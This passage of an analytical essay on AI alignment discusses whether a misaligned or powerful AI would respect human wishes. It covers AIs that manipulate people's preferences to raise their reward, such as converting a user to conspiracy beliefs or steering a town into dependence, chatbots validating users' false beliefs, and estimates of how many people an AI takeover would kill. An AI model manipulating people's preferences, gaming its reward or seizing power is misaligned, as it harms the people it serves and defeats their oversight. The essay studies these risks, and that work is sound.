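| Copies everyone's brain into a simulation and leaves the copies alone, until the first to master it become permanent dictators | Many would refuse, because they would regard the copying as death | It would prevent the copying, but the dictatorship only if the AI also asked about safeguards |

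In most of these cases the AI has to skip an obvious question, which favours Christiano's side of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares were also looking for bad readings, so their list is poor evidence of how common bad readings are. They could reply that an AI may want people to have what they want without wanting their permission. But nearly everyone wants some say over what happens to them, so an AI that ignored their refusals would deny them something they want. Such an AI would ignore refusals only if it counted people's wishes about outcomes but not their wishes about who decides.

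Asking humans more questions would not fix the nematode case, because the AI has the wrong idea of who counts. In the cases of the 2020s values and the steered humanity, it matters when the AI asks, because people's wishes change and the AI itself may change them.

### An AI that asks and also changes the answer

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. She would end up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start. The paper uses this example to ask whether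 the assistant should serve her earlier or her later preferences.

In their simplest model, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. At each step the AI either shows him some or does nothing, and if it does nothing he returns to his usual self. Bob dislikes the content at first, so he scores the first step −100. After that he likes it and scores each further step +100. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, and plans at least three steps ahead, will convert him. Over ten steps it gets −100 + 9 · 100 = 800 points, against 0 for leaving him alone. Bob's original self would score the same ten steps −1,000 in total, while his converted self would score them +1,000.

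An AI that asks permission can do the same thing. Suppose the AI's goal is for the people of a town to get what they want, and it measures this each year by the percentage of their wishes that come true. It never lies, and it never goes ahead when people say no. In the first year it asks whether they would like it to run their daily affairs, and nine in ten refuse.

The AI can fulfil only 70% of the wishes of people who run their own lives, because they want many things, some of which conflict. It could fulfil 99% of the wishes of people who want to be told what to do. So it goes on helping as people ask, but favours advice and topics of conversation that make deciding for oneself seem tiring. This unsettles people, and only 40% of their wishes come true that year. When the AI asks again the next year whether they want to be told what to do, nearly everyone says yes.

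Over *n* years, leaving people as they were scores 70*n*, and changing them scores

40 + 99(*n* − 1) = 99*n* − 59.

After two years, leaving people as they are is ahead by 140 to 139. After three, changing them is ahead by 238 to 210, and after ten by 931 to 700. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for two possible states of mind and a change that people can't reverse. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, an AI that adds up people's reactions as they happen will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Lower scores at first only delay the point at which changing people comes out ahead.

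### Three ways to reject an outcome

People can judge an outcome in three ways, and these judgements often differ. They can reject it *now*, meaning they would refuse it if they understood it and could still prevent it. They can *come to accept* it, meaning that once they are living with it they would not choose to leave. And they can reject it *on reflection*, after learning how it came about and thinking it over by their own standards.

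| Outcome | Now | Once it has happened | On reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI runs everyone's life in the town | Reject | Accept | Probably reject |
| A drinker goes into treatment under pressure from family | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Someone sends a partner a message that a chatbot wrote | Accept | Often regret | Often reject |
| An AI kills everyone | Reject | Nobody is left to object | Reject |

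An absence of later complaints proves very little, since nobody would be left to complain if an AI killed everyone. The drinker's case shows that a refusal today is not always decisive either. The fragility argument is about outcomes that people would reject both now and on reflection. If the AI caused people to accept such an outcome later, their acceptance does not count for much.

People in the managed town would probably reject what the AI did if they reflected on it, but this depends on where they start. Residents in the first year would very likely still refuse after thinking it over. Residents in the second year might be angry to learn why the AI had chosen its advice, or they might not care. If the AI has also changed the standards people use when they reflect, they might approve of what it did even after reflection.

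Users of present-day chatbots show both regret and later acceptance. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality that Claude had validated, in addition to the users who regretted sending messages that Claude had written. Some cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of these beliefs, and most still believed the distortions. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs, and much less often to conversations in which they had acted against their values.

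The study looked only at single conversations, so it would have missed anyone who changed their mind a month later. But it suggests that asking people afterwards works better when the conversation hasn't impaired their judgement. Someone who regrets sending a message can report the mistake, while someone who now believes a conspiracy theory gives the chatbot a good rating.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training on human judgements pushes models towards this kind of influence. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model to take over people's judgement, and ran best-of-n selection on up to 32 replies to each, using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting from more replies did not make responses that took over the user's judgement much more or less common, so the reward model neither encouraged dependence nor protected people from it.

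### Whose wishes count when wishes change

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for which preferences an AI should serve when it can influence them. Each either permits influence that seems bad or makes the AI too cautious to be much use.

Serving only people's *initial* preferences would protect the town, but it could trap people in those preferences. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him back if he changes his mind. This is like governing forever by the values of the 2020s. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI serving that ambition would encourage him to become a poet, and to remain one even after he came to hate it.

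Serving people's *final* preferences gives the AI even more freedom to change them, since it can ignore every objection they made along the way. The rule that converted Bob adds up people's reactions as they happen. If the AI considers only the *next* reaction, it has no reason to make slow changes like the one in the town. But it might still feed people clickbait, which pleases them at first and later makes them distrust everything it recommends.

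Another rule judges the AI's actions by the preferences people would have developed without it. This rules out helping people improve their values more than they would have anyway, and it could still push Derek into poetry. A stricter version forbids the AI to change how people's preferences develop at all, which leaves it unable to do anything in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider.

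An AI could also serve a single set of preferences chosen as the right one. Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, is one example. Someone still has to decide which preferences are right, and serving them can still turn people into something else, as it does with Derek.

Carroll and colleagues propose an eighth rule, under which the AI may act only if every version of a person would find the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Bob's two selves disagree about conspiracy content, so the AI must leave him alone. This rule looks too cautious for an AI that is supposed to be as helpful as possible, but it looks better if the aim is only to avoid outcomes that people reject, because the AI could still build a hospital that people want both before and after it exists. However, every version of a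 person that the AI *could* produce gets a veto, so a more persuasive AI may do less. For example, an AI persuasive enough to make people hate hospitals would not be allowed to build one.

The scores alone cannot determine which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence looks desirable. For example, Bob's scores could equally describe swimming lessons for someone who is afraid of water.

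### Limits on changing people

People care about how their preferences change as well as what those preferences become. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes self-development as a voluntary change of preferences through knowledge or experience, which people generally welcome. Manipulation is a deliberate change that somebody else makes without the person's permission, and it can work even on someone who knows it is happening. The swimmer who signed up for lessons is an example of self-development, whereas the town's residents never agreed to let the AI change what they wanted.

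Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn ideas like these into limits on an AI's behaviour. They think an AI that talks to people can't avoid influencing them, and that even asking a question influences them. People are more willing to accept a medical treatment when doctors tell them the share of patients who survive rather than the share who die, although the facts are the same. Kanwal and Tran also cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which altering which posts people saw changed the emotions they expressed, without any direct attempt at persuasion. So an AI that asks the town for permission affects the answer through its wording and through everything else it has shown people that year.

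One of their limits caps how far, and how fast, an AI may move people's preferences away from a baseline. If θₜ stands for people's preferences at time *t*, the limit compares the average θₜ under the AI's behaviour with the average θₜ under the baseline, using some measure of distance *d*:

Δ(t) = d(average θₜ with the AI, average θₜ under the baseline).

Each Δ(t) must stay below a fixed maximum, and their sum over time must stay within a budget. In the town, support for letting the AI run people's lives rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in a year. Suppose the distance is the change in that percentage, support would have stayed at 10% without the AI, and the maximum is 5 points. The AI would then have exceeded that maximum almost immediately.

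The usefulness of this limit depends on its baseline. For most purposes the baseline might be an AI that intervenes very little, but for a teaching system Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor. They acknowledge that no intervention would be a poor baseline where people's existing habits already harm them, as in addiction.

Another of their limits requires that people later endorse what happened. They judge this by people's preferences at the end, so the managed town would meet the requirement. They intend the limits to work together, and here the cap on influence would have to stop the AI. A further limit forbids an AI to make people's factual beliefs less accurate. It would rule out converting Bob, but not what the AI did in the town, because that AI never said anything false.

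People could also settle some of these choices in advance. In the first year, the residents could have told the AI not to choose advice based on how it would affect what they wanted later. An AI that cared about their wishes would have counted this as one of them. But if it only added up the wishes it fulfilled, breaking this one would have lowered the total very little compared with a gain of 29 points in every later year. The instruction would protect the residents only if the AI treated it as a limit on what it may do to them, whatever it expected them to say afterwards.

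## Weak care among stronger preferences

The fragility argument assumes that an AI's care has enough weight to decide what happens to people. Training might instead produce an AI that mostly wants something else, such as more and more computers, and cares about people only slightly. Some researchers find even this case hopeful, because a very powerful AI would control so much that a tiny share of its resources could give everyone a good life, provided the AI was willing to give up that share and spent it on the right thing.

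### What a small weight buys

Let 1 stand for all the resources the AI controls, and let *h* be the part it spends on people. Suppose its other preferences earn one point per unit of resources, so they score 1 − *h*. In the simplest case, its care earns *w* points for each unit spent on people, and the total is

(1 − h) + w·h = 1 − (1 − w)·h.

If the weight *w* is below 1, the AI loses one point and gains less than one for every unit it moves to people, so it gives them nothing. This is true whether *w* is 0.99 or one in a trillion.

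The result changes if the first resources spent on people matter most to the AI and each further unit matters less. One such care grows with the natural logarithm of *h*:

(1 − h) + w·ln(h).

Giving people a little more still loses one point per unit, but it now gains *w*/*h* points per unit. The gain exceeds the loss until *h* reaches *w*, so people get a share equal to the weight, which is a trillionth of everything if the weight is a trillionth.

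The table compares four kinds of care, each with a weight of one millionth. The care in the last row is fully satisfied once people have an amount *k*, here a billionth of the AI's resources.

| How the care grows | Points from the care | What people get |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to *h* | w·h | Nothing |
| With the square root of *h* | w·√h | w²/4, a quarter of a trillionth |
| With the logarithm of *h* | w·ln(h) | w, a millionth |
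| In proportion to *h*, but only up to *k* | w·h/k, and never more than w | k, a billionth |

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as *h* approaches zero, so an AI with the care in that row would give up almost anything to avoid leaving people with nothing, however small *w* was. Nobody has shown that training produces a preference like that. The care in the last row seems more natural, like that of a driver who brakes for a hedgehog but doesn't devote her life to hedgehogs. An agent with this kind of care satisfies it whenever doing so is worth more to the agent than what it gives up, which in the table means that *w* is greater than *k*.

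Whether a weak care for humans receives any resources also depends on whether the AI's other preferences can be fully satisfied. If 90% of the resources are enough to satisfy them, the remaining 10% goes to humans even if the AI's care grows only in proportion to *h* and has a weight of a trillionth, because the AI has no other use for it. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, doubts that an AI would have anything left over. If training gives it a hundred odd preferences, he expects at least one to be satisfied a little more by every extra bit of energy, which is enough for the AI to use up the remainder.

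### How little people need

The Sun gives out 3.846 × 10²⁶ watts, according to a NASA figure cited in the forum post *Welfare Biology and AI*. Humanity currently uses about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts, so a trillionth of the Sun's output is about 21 times what humanity uses.

Keeping people alive would take much less of the Sun's energy than leaving the Earth as it is. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, or about two thousandths of a trillionth of the Sun's output. The Earth catches about 450 trillionths of the Sun's light, and an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap to let that light through.

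Yudkowsky gave these figures to rebut the claim that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault would hardly miss it, but he won't send it to you unless he wants to. If he spent his whole fortune $77 at a time, he could pay for just over two billion things, far fewer than the number he could choose from.

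Paul Christiano drew a different lesson from similar arithmetic in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023). He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, mostly because keeping the Earth habitable might delay its industrial expansion by about a month. Even a tiny preference for or against people's survival would therefore outweigh the gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people spend more than that on treating fictional characters well and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

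These two arguments are compatible. Yudkowsky is right that an AI won't give humans even a small share of its resources if it doesn't want to, and Christiano is right that almost any desire to do so would be enough. People wrote most of the text the AI learned from and set most of its tasks, so it would be odd if it had no preferences about them at all. It is much less clear that people would like those preferences.

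### Optimizing hard within a small budget

Giving little weight to people limits the resources an AI devotes to them, but not how widely it searches for the best way to use those resources. Suppose the AI in the example cares for people only by valuing expressed satisfaction, and it devotes a trillionth of the Sun's output to this. Humanity now uses about 2,250 watts per person, while a small speaker that says "I'm delighted" might need one watt. If the AI counts such statements regardless of who or what makes them, speakers score 2,250 times as high per watt as people do, and the AI gives all of that power to speakers.

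If the AI's care counts only what existing people say, the AI could satisfy it by drugging them into saying the right things. The resources it gives to this care are easily enough to cover all of humanity, so a care that hardly matters to the AI could still determine everything about human lives.

A care that is easily satisfied leaves much less room for this. Suppose the AI wants only to leave people unharmed. Every plan that harms nobody then satisfies it fully, so searching more widely can't turn up an extreme plan that it would prefer. Carlsmith contrasts an agent that wants to make at least one paperclip with one that wants to make as many as possible. The first can make its paperclip and leave the rest of the universe to everyone else. An AI that left people unharmed would also not need to know what makes a life good. Even if it had never learned that people want variety, they would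 still arrange it for themselves.

The AI's other preferences will still favour whichever way of leaving people "unharmed" uses the fewest resources, and some ways that use few resources are bad. Ryan Greenblatt compares several options in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people alive in a shelter while its industry boiled the oceans would take less, and scanning their brains and running them as software might use about a trillionth. An AI whose idea of harm didn't include losing the Earth would have a reason to choose the shelter.

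An easily satisfied care is therefore safe if people would accept whatever satisfies it with the fewest resources. This condition can fail, but it is easier to meet than the one for a care that the AI maximizes. To rule out the shelter, the AI only has to care about the Earth as well. Satisfying its care would then take something like a billionth of its resources, which the AI will use for this if its care has slightly more weight than that. It doesn't have to get the balance between the Earth and everything else people value exactly right, because it has enough resources to satisfy all of these wishes completely.

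Carlsmith thinks some niceness could fairly easily make the fragility thesis false, especially for agents whose preferences take few resources to satisfy. He defines niceness as caring to some extent, for its own sake, about how things go by another agent's values on reflection. He imagines an AI that gets 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources and needs the galaxies only for the last 1%. It would lose very little by leaving most of the galaxies to others. It would also have less reason to seize power, since doing so could gain it only that last 1%.

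He adds the conditions that the AI must know how to be nice to the other agent, be motivated to be nice in that particular way, and not mix in its own values so much that it spoils the result for the other agent. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would meet these conditions.

### Exact but weak, or merely similar

An AI that gives all human values a low weight is very different from an AI whose values only resemble ours, though both could behave well in 95% of tests. People who hope that a little care will be enough often imagine the first kind, with ordinary human kindness but less of it. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that this picture is wrong.

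Suppose one AI has exactly human values but also a much stronger wish for computers, which overrides those values in 5% of tests. Another AI has something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve things, which happen to produce considerate behaviour in 95% of tests. If the first AI's stronger preferences were ever satisfied, it would act on its human values, and people would get a share of the future to use as they liked. The second AI might preserve people the way a museum preserves insects, and giving it a thousand times the resources to care for them would only expand that kind of preservation.

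The distinction is correct, and test scores can't show which kind of AI one has. But the distinction doesn't show which kind training is more likely to produce. An AI that learned about welfare from human writing is more likely to have the right idea than the second AI is.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an AI's other preferences to distort a weak care for humans, even one that starts out roughly right. They compare this to conservation. People want to preserve nature, but if they had the technology, they would probably edit out the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause agony. If they kept the larvae that eat their hosts alive, they might at least have them administer an anaesthetic. Because people also dislike suffering, they would end up preserving an altered nature. In the comments on his 2023 essay, Soares said that this kind of care would produce a "facsimile"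 of humanity, which he didn't count as humanity surviving.

A small calculation shows when this would happen. Let *x* be how far the AI alters people to suit itself, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. Suppose its other tastes gain *v*·*x* from the changes, and its care loses *w*·*x*². The best choice for the AI is

x = v / (2w),

or 1 if this is more than 1. If *v* is a tenth of *w*, the AI makes 5% of the changes it would like. If *v* is at least twice *w*, it makes all of them. Its wish for computers doesn't appear in the formula, however strong it is. What matters is how the AI's care for people compares with its other preferences *about people*, and all of these may be tiny.

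If the loss from a change of size *x* is *w*·*x* instead of *w*·*x*², the loss per unit of change is the same for small changes as for large ones, so the AI changes nothing as long as *v* is less than *w*. An AI that treated altering people without their consent as something it doesn't do would behave this way.

The comparison with conservation is also less worrying if an AI respects people's refusals, because people, unlike parasites, can refuse the edits, and nearly all of them would.

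Soares remarked that he wouldn't simply grant the fish's wishes if the same money could also teach them friendship. This reasoning applies to a tiny budget too. If designing new human-like creatures earned the AI 1.01 points per unit, and helping existing people earned it 1 point, it would spend the whole budget on the new creatures. Only caring about the people who already exist would prevent this, because no new creature could take their place.

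### Small preferences that are not kind

Christiano expects some kindness because training probably gives an AI many loosely related preferences. The more it has, the better the chance that at least a trillionth of their total weight is kind. Humans, the only example so far, seem willing to spend more than a millionth of their resources on creatures weaker than themselves. Yudkowsky replies that human kindness came from many accidents of our history, such as trading favours and understanding other people by imagining being them. Christiano thinks a long list of accidents counts against Yudkowsky's view. If ten different things made humans kinder, other minds probably have several such things in their history too, though not the same ones. An AI, for instance, learns to imitate people who are often kind, and treating people kindly is useful to it during training.

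Wei Dai asked why an AI with a trillionth of its weight on protecting weaker agents couldn't also have a trillionth on enjoying the suffering of its enemies, or on having arbitrary power over others. Cruelty would take as few resources as kindness. Dai thought that, from a purely selfish point of view, an outcome where such an AI killed everyone might be better than one where it carried out whatever its preferences added up to. Dai also worried that readers of Christiano's argument would imagine only two possible results of losing control to AI, death or a small utopia, and would take the risk too lightly.

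Christiano answered that he had never ruled out preferences like these, and had objected only to the idea that an AI wouldn't care about people one way or the other. He thought an AI could quite plausibly care about people in ways they wouldn't like, and he included this in his estimate of a roughly 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions. But he thought spite was much less likely to develop in AIs than in humans, because it would gain an AI nothing in training. An AI might learn to make threats, but as a means and not for pleasure. Dai suggested that spite could arise anyway if developers trained AIs against each other to make them more competitive, or if they tried to teach an AI a sense of justice and also taught it to enjoy punishment.

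Christiano's answer is fairly convincing about reinforcement learning, because developers constantly reward AIs for being pleasant to users and hardly ever for being cruel to them. It is less convincing about pre-training, because human writing contains plenty of revenge and domination.

Another commenter noted that a kind preference isn't enough if stronger preferences conflict with it. Humans may spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but they spend far more on raising animals for meat, milk and eggs. Many people who eat chicken would sincerely like chickens to have better lives. A powerful AI would probably have no such profitable use for people, but if it did, caring about them very slightly would not protect them.

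### Estimates of how many would die

In his notes, Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die as a result, with a 25% chance that nobody survives. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He identifies three causes of death.

| Cause | Harm | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry makes the Earth uninhabitable or uses it up | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
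| Killing people makes the takeover easier or more secure | About 25% of people die on average, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5%, if industry doesn't cause extinction |
| The AIs want people dead, or want to change them so much that it amounts to death | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |

A small amount of care matters most for deaths caused by the AIs' industry. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they prefer it themselves or through trade with others who want humans to survive, such as aliens the AIs expect to meet. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that a small motive exists and saves people from the AIs' industry. He raises people's chances of survival a little further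 because the motive might be large, or the AIs might not want to expand quickly.

Greenblatt gives three reasons why a small motive to spare people might fail. An AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed like a large loss. Several AIs might be racing each other for resources, so that any one that slowed down to spare people would lose a large share. Or the AIs might never act on the motive. People and organizations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to their main work, even easy ones, and AIs might be too, though Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely.

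Competition among AIs could also eliminate weak care for humans. In a LessWrong discussion of whether AIs would be slightly nice, one commenter argued that AIs that were better at gaining resources and at building even better successors would come to outnumber the others. Caring about humans probably wouldn't help with either. Weak care would survive only if the AIs learned to make binding agreements before this process had gone very far, or if one AI got so far ahead that it had no rivals.

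Weak care for people does much less to prevent deaths from the takeover itself. Killing people might decide whether the AI wins, and an AI that cared about them only slightly wouldn't risk losing everything to spare them. Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without doing so.

One commenter on the notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Most of this came from possible dealings with aliens, and only 1% from preferences learned in training. The commenter reasoned that if developers could give an AI care for people that survived hard optimization, alignment would have gone well enough to prevent a takeover. If an AI that took over did have something like care, the commenter expected it nearly always to create crude simulated humans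 that praised it constantly. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12% lowers the chance that a small motive saves people from industry from about 70% to about 10%, so most of the disagreement is about the probability that AIs would care at all, which nobody has measured.

A takeover would be evidence that training had gone badly, as the commenter says. But an AI could seize power because it strongly wants computers and still have a weak, fairly accurate care for people. Developers could fail to control an AI's strongest preferences and still get a weak one roughly right, so the commenter's 1% for learned preferences seems too low.

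Greenblatt's figures are about death, but people would also reject some outcomes they survived. He counts some other outcomes as death if the people affected would think them as bad as dying, such as an AI rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. But people living in a shelter after the oceans had boiled would count as survivors, and so would people living comfortably under AIs that never let them decide anything important. Greenblatt notes that humanity would lose its power in any of these futures, even if nobody died.
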